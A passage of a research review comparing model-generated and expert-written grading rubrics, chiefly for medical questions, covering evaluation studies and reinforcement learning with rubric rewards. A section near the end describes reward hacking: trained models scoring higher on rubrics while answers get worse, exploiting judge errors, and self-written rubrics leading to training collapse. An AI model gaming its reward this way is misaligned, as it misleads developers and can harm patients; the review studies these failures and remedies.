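In one published example, a model given only instructions wrote ten sensible-sounding criteria for a query from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit, but it attached negative points to five that describe good behaviour. An answer loses five points, for instance, if it "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". The five positive criteria are worth 17 points and the five negative ones take away 17, so a perfect answer that satisfied all ten would score zero. Comparing only the wording of rubrics can miss such mistakes completely. They may explain why physicians' answers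 averaged slightly below zero under rubrics generated this way.

Random examples raised the average score to 0.397, so almost any examples seem to fix most of the problem. The table overstates the benefit of choosing relevant examples, because the model wrote out its reasoning first in the test with random examples but not in the one with retrieved examples. When it reasoned first in both tests, the correlation was 0.495 with retrieved examples and 0.466 with random ones.

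*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no expert rubrics. The paper comes from Handshake AI, which also sells expert labour. The method has a model write five draft rubrics, then tests them on sample answers from a stronger model and a weaker one. A criterion's "strong–weak edge" is the share of the stronger model's answers that pass it minus the share of the weaker model's. If 80 percent of the stronger model's answers pass and 30 percent of the weaker model's do, the edge is 0.5. The method keeps the draft with the highest average edge, adds criteria for what that draft missed, and removes any criterion that has an edge below −0.1 or that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy.

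Across five benchmarks, scores from Rubricon's rubrics agreed with those from expert rubrics 9 percent better than the best competing method's did. A second round of adding and removing criteria consistently improved agreement. This doesn't necessarily contradict RubricBench, where refinement didn't help, because Rubricon gives the model new information about how real answers score. The 9 percent figure only compares Rubricon with other generators, so it doesn't show how close any of them comes to an expert.

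The method can also overlook criteria that an expert might add. If no current model satisfies a criterion, its edge is zero, so choosing the draft with the highest average edge gives no credit for including it. Tkachenko and colleagues try to compensate by writing an answer that satisfies the whole rubric and having another model list what the answer still lacks, but that model may also fail to identify the missing criteria.

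### The same ranking with higher scores

*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison for a developer choosing between models. Its 282 questions came from patients and relatives who contacted the helpline of the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network, an American charity. They include whether someone whose father and grandfather died of the disease should get screened, and how a family should decide about stopping treatment.

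Two oncology fellows (doctors training as cancer specialists) independently wrote a rubric for each question, with sample answers from four models to help them. GPT-4.1 reworded rubrics that two LLM judges had applied very differently. A model then merged the two fellows' versions, and a third fellow decided which criteria to keep and how many points to assign. This produced 3,130 criteria, about 11 per question. GPT-5 then wrote its own rubrics from the same guidelines, also with answers from four models.

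GPT-5 scored answers from 22 models under both the expert and the generated rubrics. Scores averaged 17.9 points higher under the generated ones, and Grok 4's score rose from 80.4 to 95.2 percent. But 18 of the 22 models moved by at most one place in the ranking.

So the generated rubrics could replace the fellows' rubrics for choosing between models, but not for deciding whether a model is good enough. A hospital that required a score of 90 percent would reject all 22 models under the fellows' rubrics, where the best score was 82.3 percent, but would accept at least one under GPT-5's. The generated rubrics also leave little room to measure improvement in the best models.

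The stable ranking was easier to achieve because the models differed widely in ability. They ranged from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to GPT-5, and their scores under the fellows' rubrics ranged from 46.5 to 82.3 percent. Each score was also an average over 282 questions, so mistakes on individual questions could cancel out. A rubric that ranks models well can therefore still be unreliable for any one patient's question. Canvas Medical's study, which ranked ten notes on the same case, found much weaker agreement between rubrics.

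### Experts who preferred the automated rubric

In a small test by Hwang and colleagues, human-written rubrics came last. Five experts each chose five computer science research questions close to their own field. For each question, they ranked three AI-written reports, then saw three rubrics and ranked those. A person had written one rubric for an earlier project, a model had written another from its own knowledge, and Claude Opus 4 had made the third by collecting key points from a pool of reports and merging them.

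Each rubric was in 50 head-to-head comparisons. The pooled rubric won 70 percent of its comparisons, the model's unaided rubric won 40 percent, and the human rubric won 28 percent. The pooled rubric's lead over each of the others was statistically significant, even with only 25 questions.

The experts ranked the rubrics by how much important content they covered, how comprehensive they were and how useful they would have been for the task. Those standards favour long lists, which models produce easily. The experts didn't check whether the rubric they preferred led to better scores. They separately rated how fully each report covered what they expected. Scores from the pooled rubrics agreed with those ratings on only 58 to 60 percent of pairs, with ties allowed, so experts can evidently like a rubric without agreeing with the scores it gives.

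Even so, this is evidence against assuming that any human rubric is better. The pooled rubric had an advantage because it drew on several reports about the question, while a human author has limited time to read.

In an earlier study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked experts and ordinary users in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria for three tasks in their field, and had five models do the same. Experts tended to write criteria about facts, often to prevent misconceptions that could cause trouble later. Ordinary users cared more about whether an answer was clear and easy to use. The models' criteria mostly checked whether the answer did what the prompt had asked, much like the generated rubric for the SQL question.

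The experts, ordinary users and models then saw an answer and could revise their criteria. Experts added criteria in response to errors in the answer and ordinary users in response to gaps, while models only added criteria that described features the answer already had. Any method that shows a model sample answers therefore risks producing a rubric that rewards whatever those answers have in common, including their mistakes.

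### Editing an answer and watching both rubrics

Skalnes and colleagues argue that correlation on a fixed set of answers doesn't show whether raising an answer's score on a generated rubric also raises its score on the expert's, which is what a developer most needs to know. In October 2026 they proposed a direct test called interventional transfer. A model edits an answer so that it passes or fails every criterion in one rubric, changing as little as possible. A judge then scores the original and the edited answer with the other rubric.

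Suppose the other rubric has n criteria, of which the original answer passes p₀ and the edited answer passes p₁. If the edit was an improvement, the measure is the share of failed criteria that the answer gains:

Q⁺ = (p₁ − p₀) / (n − p₀)

If the edit made the answer worse, it is the share of passed criteria that the answer loses:

Q⁻ = (p₀ − p₁) / p₀

For example, an expert rubric for the acetaminophen question might have four criteria: the dose for 50 kg, the daily maximum, a warning about liver disease, and advice to see a doctor if the fever lasts. The fluent answer meets the last two, so n is 4 and p₀ is 2. A generated rubric might have three: the liver warning, the advice about a doctor, and a reminder to drink fluids.

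To make the answer pass the generated rubric, the editor adds a sentence about fluids. The answer still meets two expert criteria, so Q⁺ is 0. To make it fail, the editor deletes the liver warning and the advice about a doctor. The answer now meets no expert criteria, so Q⁻ is 1. The generated rubric can therefore be used to detect when this answer gets worse, but not to improve it. If the rubric had also included the daily maximum, Q⁺ would have been one half.

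The real experiment used 105 HealthBench queries, 15 from each of the benchmark's seven themes. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote and edited the answers, and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged them. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 5 wrote the generated rubrics. The researchers ignored the criteria's point values and reworded negative criteria as positive ones, which avoids the kind of sign error in the labour example.

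| Edit to the answer | Effect on the other rubric | Average length after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the generated rubric | Loses 55 to 70% of the expert criteria it had passed | 42% of the original |
| Fail the expert rubric | Loses 40 to 65% of the generated criteria it had passed | 62% |
| Pass the generated rubric | Gains 11% of the failed expert criteria with Opus 5's rubrics, and no significant share with the others | 146% |
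| Pass the expert rubric | Gains a significant share of the failed generated criteria only with Qwen's rubrics | 123% |

Damage carried over from one rubric to the other far more than improvement did. This was also true of answers from most of the other models the researchers tried, but not those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Standard measures didn't reveal this pattern. On the same queries, all three generators got middling scores, with few significant differences between them.

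The last row of the table shows that an answer can improve by the physicians' standard while its score under the generated rubric stays almost the same. A developer who relied on the generated rubric as a benchmark could therefore miss real progress.

The table shows that answers lost more than half their length on average when edited to fail the generated rubric, even though the editor had instructions to keep changes small. This is a weakness in the experiment, because deleting that much of any medical answer would remove some of what a physician wants, regardless of the rubric. Part of the 55 to 70 percent may reflect deletion alone. A useful control would delete random sentences until the answer was equally short and count how many more expert criteria it failed.

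Edits for one criterion at a time show the same pattern, and they are less open to this objection because the harmful ones shortened answers by only 8 percent. When the editor made an answer fail a generated criterion it had passed, the result on at least one expert criterion also changed 43 to 53 percent of the time, compared with only 13 to 18 percent when the editor made an answer pass a criterion it had failed. The asymmetry is probably real, though the comparison is not perfectly fair because harmful edits changed about twice as many words as helpful ones.

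Generated rubrics may still be useful for training, despite the gain of only 11 percent. The edits were deliberately minimal, whereas training can change a model's answers much more broadly, and some models trained on generated rubrics have improved their scores on expert rubrics.

### Why the results don't conflict

Most of these findings make sense if a generated rubric contains requirements that models' answers already tend to meet and lacks many of those they tend to miss. Skalnes and colleagues found some direct support for this. On a scale from 0 to 9, generated criteria that the original answer passed scored about 4.5 for similarity to an expert criterion, while those it failed scored about 3.5.

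An expert rubric might have ten criteria, six that are common knowledge and four that models often miss, while a generated rubric has only the six common ones. Suppose a strong model's answer meets all six common criteria and two of the other four, and a weak model's answer meets three common criteria and one of the other four.

| Answer | Expert rubric | Generated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 80% | 100% |
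| Weak model | 40% | 50% |

Both rubrics rank the strong model first, but the generated one gives higher scores and leaves the strong model no room to improve, as in PanCanBench. When an editor changes the strong answer so that it fails the generated rubric, it also fails six of the eight expert criteria it had met. The original answer already passes the generated rubric, so editing it to pass would change nothing and gain no expert criteria. This resembles the result of interventional transfer.

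Suppose one answer meets all six criteria that the two rubrics share but none of the four found only in the expert rubric, while a second answer meets five of the shared criteria and all four others. The expert rubric scores the first answer 60 percent and the second 90, while the generated rubric scores them 100 and 83. Generated rubrics would do badly on a benchmark of such pairs, and RubricBench deliberately collected pairs in which the worse answer has obvious attractions.

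This picture is too simple, since generated rubrics also contain criteria that no expert wrote. But it fits the evidence on which methods worked. More samples or more reflection from the same model helped little. The successful methods gave the model information it didn't have, such as physicians' rubrics for similar queries in RubricRAG, a pool of reports in Hwang and colleagues' test, and the results of scoring real answers in Rubricon.

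*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that removing the criteria and levels from an exam-marking rubric, but keeping the official answer, had no measurable effect on the marks. Without the official answer, judges spread their marks as widely as before only on questions they could solve themselves, such as a mathematics problem. An expert rubric seems to be valuable mostly for the knowledge in it, and much less for its careful wording.

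### Flaws in expert rubrics

Most of these comparisons treat the human rubric as correct, so a generated rubric gets no credit for including something important that the human one omits, and the addition may count as a hallucination. The main exceptions are RubricBench's accuracy test, which used people's choices between answers as the standard, and Hwang and colleagues' preference test.

Expert rubrics have flaws. The physicians' rubric for the woman in labour gives seven points for saying that "light pressure" may help a prolonged labour progress, but takes away ten for advising "light abdominal pressure" to stimulate contractions. The two criteria may refer to different kinds of pressure, but a judge has no way to know, and an answer that follows the first could easily lose more than it gains. Four of the rubric's 14 criteria also reward some version of getting help or going to a better-equipped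 facility, and a fifth penalises failing to advise it.

This kind of repetition is common. When Skalnes and colleagues edited answers to fail one physician criterion at a time, the result on at least one other criterion in the same rubric also changed 53 percent of the time. The physicians' rubrics were more repetitive than any of the generated ones. Repetition gives some points extra weight, whether or not the rubric's author intended it.

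A rubric can also miss plain mistakes. In PanCanBench, o3 scored highest under the fellows' rubrics but made factual errors more often than other GPT-family models. Llama 3.1 (8B) described stage III pancreatic cancer as having spread to distant organs, which defines stage IV. A patient who believed this could give up on treatment that might still cure them. No rubric can list every false statement a model might make, so the researchers separately had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web to verify each claim.

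Experts seem to agree more about whether a criterion is valid than about how to judge an answer. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark in law and finance, reports 93.9 percent agreement between experts on whether rubrics were valid. When two PanCanBench fellows marked the same answers, their Cohen's kappa was only 0.52, about the same as GPT-5's agreement with them. Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed only about half the time on which of two reports was better. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that experts readily accept a colleague's criterion even when they might not have thought of it or given it the same weight.

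Clearer wording doesn't necessarily solve this, because judges who agree may share a mistake. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, rewriting the clauses that LLM judges disagreed on increased the judges' agreement with one another but not with people. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly higher when the researchers rewrote undisputed clauses instead, although the differences could be due to chance.

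On RubricBench, human criteria led to many more correct verdicts than generated ones, but in medicine the physicians' rubric is usually the only standard available for judging generated criteria. When an editor revised answers to pass generated criteria they had initially failed, 82 to 87 percent of those criteria had no effect on the score under the physicians' rubric. Some of these are probably trivial, like a reminder to drink fluids. Others may be things a physician would have wanted but didn't write down. A researcher could find out by mixing them with physicians' own criteria and asking other physicians which ones a good answer needs, without telling them the source of each.

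Most of the studies also lack a second expert rubric for comparison. Without one, RubricRAG's correlation of 0.545 is hard to interpret, because two physicians who wrote rubrics independently would probably not reach 1 either. At Canvas Medical, clinicians' rubrics agreed only moderately. PanCanBench already has the material for a similar check, because two fellows wrote separate rubrics for every question before these were merged. Scoring the 22 models with each fellow's original rubric would show how much of the 17.9-point difference exceeds the normal difference between two specialists.

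## Training experiments that use rubrics as the reward

Interventional transfer shows the effect of a small edit to a single answer, but developers also want to use rubrics for training, which changes the model itself. In SPRI's fine-tuning experiment, models imitated answers that another model had written following its own principles. Newer experiments mostly use reinforcement learning instead, in which the model being trained writes the answers and a rubric determines the reward.

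Reinforcement learning is easiest when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks where a program can't do this. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a checkable answer as the simplest case of a rubric, with only one criterion.

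### How a rubric becomes a reward

For each question, the model writes several answers. An LLM judge marks every answer against each criterion, giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Each answer's reward is the weighted share of criteria it passes, calculated like the note scores in Canvas Medical's study but on a scale from 0 to 1.

Most of the experiments then use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that compares each answer with the others to the same question. If the rewards have mean m and standard deviation d, an answer with reward Rᵢ has the advantage

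Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − m) / d

GRPO adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment and penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point. The model then answers more questions, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a rubric for the acetaminophen question has three criteria: the correct dose for 50 kg (weight 5), the daily maximum (weight 3) and a warning about liver disease (weight 2). The model writes four answers.

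| Answer | Dose | Daily maximum | Liver warning | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1.0 | +1.37 |
| B | Pass | Fail | Pass | 0.7 | +0.34 |
| C | Fail | Pass | Pass | 0.5 | −0.34 |
| D | Fail | Fail | Pass | 0.2 | −1.37 |

The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.29. Training makes answers like A much more likely and answers like D much less likely, with smaller changes for B and C.

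The liver warning has no effect here because all four answers include it. Removing the criterion would leave every advantage the same. A criterion that no answer meets has no effect either. The model can learn only from criteria that some of its answers pass and others fail, and which criteria those are changes as the model improves.

Many of the medical results below are HealthBench scores. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that penalties can make the score for one conversation negative, but a negative average across conversations is set to zero.

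### Generated rubrics against physicians' rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the science ones, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. The two models also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which wrote 16 answers to each question for GPT-4o-mini to judge.

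"Rubrics as Rewards" tested two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. The first was a weighted sum of the criteria an answer met, with weights from 0.3 for an optional criterion to 1 for an essential one. In the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The single score worked better overall. Compared with training on a judge's score without a rubric, it gave relative improvements of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

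A second experiment directly compared generated rubrics with physicians' rubrics. The researchers trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and used the physicians' rubrics to test it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubrics, written without reference answers | 32.0% |
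| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Generated rubrics, written with reference answers | 35.9% |

Generated rubrics therefore trained the model about as well as physicians' rubrics, even by the physicians' standard. Their 1.1-point lead probably means little. A set-up that appears to be the same scored 37.2 percent in another of the paper's comparisons, so differences of about a point may be noise.

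This result depended partly on the reference answers, which showed the rubric generator what a good response looked like. Without them, the gain over training with no rubric fell from 12.0 points to 8.1, barely more than the gain from giving the judge a reference answer and no rubric.

One of the medical questions shows how a reference answer can improve a rubric. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 to avoid overcorrection, and the rubric makes 150 an essential criterion. A model writing the rubric from the question alone might well have used 780. But if the reference answer were wrong, training on this rubric would teach the wrong dose.

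Some of Gunjal and colleagues' results cast doubt on their conclusion that expert guidance is "crucial" for generated rubrics. A model trained with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers scored 34.2 percent, close to the 34.8 percent with physicians' rubrics. Rubrics from five other generators, also written without reference answers, led to scores between 31.1 and 32.7 percent. A better generator may make up for much of what is lost without a reference answer.

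The paper describes the reference answers as "written by experts or stronger LLMs", so they weren't necessarily expert work either. Those for the 40,000 questions came from existing datasets. In the HealthBench experiment, they were probably answers that physicians had approved. If so, the method replaced a physician's rubric with one of these answers, which still takes expert time.

Experts may be most useful for anticipating mistakes. Removing the pitfall criteria from the generated rubrics did not change the trained model's score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfall criteria are hard to generate because the writer has to predict how a model will fail, which often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

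### Reusing physicians' criteria

Another option is to reuse criteria that physicians have already written. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed part of HealthBench into 29 criteria that can apply to many questions. They used the benchmark's health data tasks, such as writing a clinical summary from laboratory results, because leading models do worst on them.

Software first grouped about 5,000 criteria by similarity of meaning. For example, a criterion that forbids inventing a laboratory result and one that requires the correct symptoms would both be about staying faithful to the evidence. Experts then corrected the groups, removed outliers and settled on a final list of 29 criteria. Two experts checked 500 of the assignments to groups, a tenth of the total, and agreed on 95 percent of them.

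For each new question, a model rates the relevance of all 29 criteria and keeps the most relevant. Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 on held-out health data tasks when training used only the selected criteria, but 0.051 when it used all of them. A rule about the format of a clinical note is useless for a question about diagnosis and may distort the answer.

When graded with the physicians' rubrics, models trained with the 29 criteria did better than models trained with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question. Yang and colleagues call the results "competitive" with training on the rubrics the physicians wrote for each question. The method also did best on CSEDB, a Chinese clinical benchmark with separate human-written rubrics.

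CSEDB is a fairer test than HealthBench, because none of the 29 criteria came from CSEDB. HealthBench usually has 11 criteria per conversation, so 5,000 criteria would cover about 450 conversations. If those included the test conversations, the 29 criteria came partly from the test's own marking scheme.

Some of the benefit may also come from showing the criteria to the model before it answers, which the method does both during and after training. GPT-5, which the researchers didn't train, also improved when they added the selected criteria to its prompt.

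The 29 general criteria may have beaten rubrics for the individual question because they came from physicians, while the specific rubrics came from a model. The tasks may also suit general criteria. Much of what a good laboratory summary needs is already in the data, as with Canvas Medical's notes, so a criterion like "stay faithful to the evidence" covers a lot. It would not help a judge determine the right dose of acetaminophen. Yang and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to all health tasks, and they present the method as spreading the cost of expert work over more questions, not eliminating it.

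### Searching before writing

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes DR-Rubric, a method in which a model looks up information it may lack before writing any criteria. The model searches in several rounds, each building on the last, for facts, constraints and common mistakes that should affect the marking. It then turns its findings into criteria that a judge can check one at a time.

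The researchers trained copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model with rubrics from different sources. The averages below combine three tests of search and research with three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Source of the training rubrics | Search and research | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| Existing benchmark rubrics | 51.0 | 68.9 |
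| GPT-5, after searching | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini, after searching | 51.1 | 72.0 |
| The trained model itself, third round | 49.4 | 73.0 |

Rubrics from GPT-5 and Gemini did about as well as the benchmark rubrics on the research tests and better on the multiple-choice tests. This is weak evidence about how they compare with experts' rubrics. Mei and colleagues call the benchmark rubrics "expert-authored", but they include the two sets from *Rubrics as Rewards*, which GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of searching, because it includes no rubrics that GPT-5 or Gemini wrote without searching.

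GPT-5's rubrics averaged 24 criteria of about five words each, and 96 percent of the rubrics contained a numerical threshold, compared with 2 percent of the benchmark rubrics. Numbers are easy to check, but they aren't always what the user needs, and searching can supply facts without showing which ones matter to the user. For a question about whether artificial turf can cause permanent lung damage, one part of GPT-5's rubric rewards stating how many litres of air an adult breathes per minute.

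### Writing in separate steps

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) splits rubric writing into three steps without adding outside information. For each writing task, a model first proposes 15 to 20 qualities that a good text might need. It then merges overlapping qualities until five to eight remain, and finally describes what a text must do to earn each score. The same model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the comparison rubrics in a single call.

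| Training of a 4-billion-parameter model | Score on WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None | 0.681 |
| Imitating good texts, no rubrics | 0.725 |
| Imitation with one-call rubrics | 0.719 |
| Imitation with stepwise rubrics | 0.816 |
| One-call rubrics, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 |
| Stepwise rubrics, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 |

The stepwise rubrics led by 0.097 both before and after reinforcement learning, which added 0.047 with either kind of rubric. Their advantage therefore came from using them to choose the texts to imitate and to tell the model what to aim for. There is no sign that they worked better as a reward, although further gains may be harder to achieve from a higher starting point.

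Four experts also scored texts without knowing which model had written them. They gave the trained 4-billion-parameter model 0.708 and the untrained one 0.546. This supports the method as a whole, but the experts didn't compare the two kinds of rubric.

Another test used rubrics as feedback for revising texts by other models. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, criteria from a small trained generator gave a score of 0.864, compared with 0.838 for human-curated criteria. With LongCat, the human-curated criteria worked best. Generated rubrics may have an advantage in writing tasks because much of what a task requires follows from the request itself.

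### Changing the criteria during training

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the model learns to satisfy it, so *RARE* replaces criteria that every current answer meets. In its main test, the model writes eight video scripts for each request. If all eight get full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 looks for a remaining difference in quality between them and writes a new criterion for it. The other criteria stay the same.

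In one example, eight scripts included every element the user had requested, so the criterion for including them no longer distinguished between the scripts. The replacement criterion was whether the script explained its events. A script that revealed its ghost to be a fear of failure, but never accounted for the supernatural events, now scored zero on that criterion, while one whose ending made sense of the earlier clues kept full marks.

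On a 100-point scale, fixed rubrics raised the average script score from 63.7 to 72.0, and replacing criteria raised it to 75.8. New criteria that penalised an observed flaw worked better than new criteria that rewarded a desired quality, which scored 74.0. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' explanation for their pitfall criteria. A model may be bad at predicting mistakes but can write a useful criterion after seeing them.

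GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and scored the final scripts, so the scores could reflect its own biases. But in a blind comparison of 60 pairs of scripts, most human raters preferred the script produced with evolving rubrics in 38 pairs and the one produced with fixed rubrics in 13. The raters were computer science doctoral students, not screenwriters. Scores rose less on two other benchmarks, by 0.11 points on BiGGen Bench's five-point scale and 0.08 on WritingBench's ten-point scale.

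RARE revises a rubric using the current answers. AMARIS also uses a record of earlier answers, problems and revisions, to detect recurring faults and avoid repeating changes that failed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AMARIS to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, and scored it with HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. It reached 36.0 percent, compared with 33.0 for the best competing method and 22.7 before training.

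A separate test, which used one shared rubric for all medical questions, shows where the improvement came from. The model scored 33.7 percent when the rubric never changed, 33.9 percent when revisions ignored the earlier record, and 35.5 percent when revisions used it. But a new model trained from the start on the final version of that rubric, with no further changes, also scored 35.5 percent.

So on this medical test, the rubric didn't have to keep changing once AMARIS had found a good version. A specialist can review a finished rubric before training more easily than one that changes at every step. Several training runs could also share the computation used to develop a reusable rubric. AMARIS processed about 2.7 million tokens (pieces of words) per training step, or over a billion in 400 steps, although running this in parallel lengthened training by only about 5 percent.

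A shared rubric also did almost as well as rubrics for each question in the main medical test (35.6 percent against 36.0). In RARE's experiment, a fixed rubric for each type of video did slightly better than a fixed rubric for each request (72.8 against 72.0). Together with Health-SCORE, these results suggest that training may need less specific guidance than scoring a single answer, perhaps because training combines what is learned from thousands of questions. The shared rubrics were still specific to a field or task, unlike the generic list that did badly in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

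### The cost of applying expert criteria

Applying criteria costs very little once experts have written them. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on part of AdvancedIF, a set of complicated instructions with an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria each. Gemini 3 Flash did all the judging, which cost about $12.

Each of the 50 training steps used 32 prompts with eight answers per prompt, for a total of 12,800 answers and about 95,000 marks across all steps. The judging therefore cost about a tenth of a cent per answer. Experts making the same marks at ten seconds each would have needed about 265 hours, or $26,500 at $100 an hour.

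Writing the criteria probably costs far more than judging. At Canvas Medical's $56 per rubric, rubrics for all 402 prompts in the experiment would have cost about $22,500. Canvas Medical's rubrics were for different tasks and the real price is unknown, but judging costs so little by comparison that making it cheaper would hardly change the total.

The training was cheap, but it may have improved the model only slightly. The average score on 81 held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but the researchers had used the same prompts to pick the best of ten versions of the model. When they generated new answers and had GPT-5.4-mini judge them, the gain was 0.023 and could have been due to chance.

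### Higher rewards, worse answers

A model can sometimes earn a higher reward without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. The weighted sum allows this even with a perfect judge. In the acetaminophen example, answer C earns 0.5 for the daily maximum and the liver warning, although its dose is wrong. An answer that gave only the correct dose would also earn 0.5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones. One alternative is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them.

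The judge can also make mistakes that the model learns to exploit. To detect this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the same answers with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another family of models. If the training judge's scores are much higher, the model has probably learned to exploit its mistakes. As a remedy, the method randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so that the rubric varies between steps.

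This concern applies to *Rubrics as Rewards*, where GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and in the main tests. The HealthBench tests used physicians' rubrics, but some of the gain could still come from wording that GPT-4o-mini tends to accept.

A stronger judge can't fix a gap in the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a medical model's answers before and after it was trained with a strong judge. When GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 assessed the answers with the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4 percent.

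The paper treats this as evidence that the answers got worse. This is plausible because a model's answers can meet every criterion while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't measure. But the judges without the rubric were also language models, and such judges often chose the worse answer on RubricBench. To settle this, physicians would need to compare the two versions without knowing which was which. Even so, the reversal is too large to ignore, and a developer who looked only at the rubric score would have seen only improvement.

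The risk grows if a model keeps writing the rubrics for its own training. Mei and colleagues deliberately continued this process with a 30-billion-parameter model. Each round trained the next rubric writer on the faults of the previous one. In the fourth round, the model's average score on search and research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7, and in the fifth, training broke down completely.

The share of rewards that were either 0 or almost 1 rose from 5 percent in the second round to 20 percent in the third, which was a warning of the collapse. Mei and colleagues recommend stopping when this share exceeds both 15 percent and twice its previous value. Extreme rewards are a problem for GRPO because when a group of answers all get the same reward, each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them.

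Most remedies work during training. *RubricArmor* repairs faulty rubrics before training and can be combined with the other remedies. Experts can also intervene most easily at this stage, because the rubric is finished and the model has not yet learned to exploit it.

### Whose criteria measured the improvement

A higher score on generated criteria may only show that a model has learned to meet the kind of criteria other models generate. Improvement on criteria that experts wrote independently is stronger evidence that a generated rubric can replace expert guidance in training.

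| Study | Source of the training criteria | Standard for the reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Models, with and without reference answers | Physicians' rubrics; multiple-choice science test |
| Wu and colleagues | Models, with revisions during training | Physicians' rubrics in medicine; other benchmarks elsewhere |
| Yang and colleagues | Physicians, condensed with expert help | Physicians' and other human-written rubrics |
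| Rao and Callison-Burch | Experts | Experts' criteria |
| Mei and colleagues | Models, after searching | Multiple-choice and research benchmarks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Models, in separate steps | Generated criteria; ratings by four experts |
| *RARE* | Models, with replacements during training | Twelve fixed criteria; preferences of five students |

The first two studies provide the best evidence for generated rubrics. In both, training raised a small model's score on physicians' rubrics to about 36 percent. Interventional transfer found much smaller gains, but it made only minimal edits and started with answers from a much stronger model.

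The small models had far more room to improve than leading models do. Before training, Wu and colleagues' model earned less than a quarter of HealthBench's points, so it must have left out many things that stronger models routinely include. Training with a generated rubric can teach a model to include them. A leading model already includes most of them, and its remaining mistakes may be the ones that generated rubrics overlook.

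The experiments don't test this, because the models they trained had at most 32 billion parameters and much stronger models often wrote the rubrics. A better test would be to train a leading model on rubrics from a model of similar ability, and compare it with a copy trained on physicians' rubrics. Physicians should also read some of the answers, since LLM judges graded them in the HealthBench experiments.

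### Principles supplied after training

Training on rubrics builds their standards into the model, so a hospital with different rules might need to retrain it. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, published in November 2026 by researchers at Duke University and independent collaborators, tries to avoid this by training a model to follow whatever principles appear in its prompt, including ones that were not in its training data.

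The model learns to write a draft, criticise it against the principles and revise it if necessary. It first imitates examples of this process, written mostly by GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning then improves its performance. Each training prompt comes with a random selection of principles, so the model can't simply memorise one set.

The reward comes from an LLM judge and simple rules, not from a rubric. The judge compares the revised answer with the model's own draft, and the draft with an answer from the original model. The second comparison stops the model from earning an easy reward by writing a bad draft and then fixing it. The judge also ranks the answers within each group. The rules reward the right format and penalise excessive length.

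The researchers trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on new principles. An LLM judge preferred the trained models' answers to those of models that only had the principles in their prompts 82.5 to 94.7 percent of the time. The trained models also won 66.8 to 86.9 percent of comparisons with models that were told to criticise and revise their answers but had no special training. They did better in medicine and finance too, where the principles came partly from published standards of professional ethics, and serious violations became less common.

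A hospital could therefore change its rules by editing a prompt instead of paying for another round of training. But someone still has to write the rules, and the LLM judge assesses only how well an answer follows them. If a hospital's rules gave the wrong maximum dose, a model that followed them better could be more dangerous. The researchers also left out law because they had trouble validating the judge there.

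## Studies in which experts seed, check or correct machine guidance

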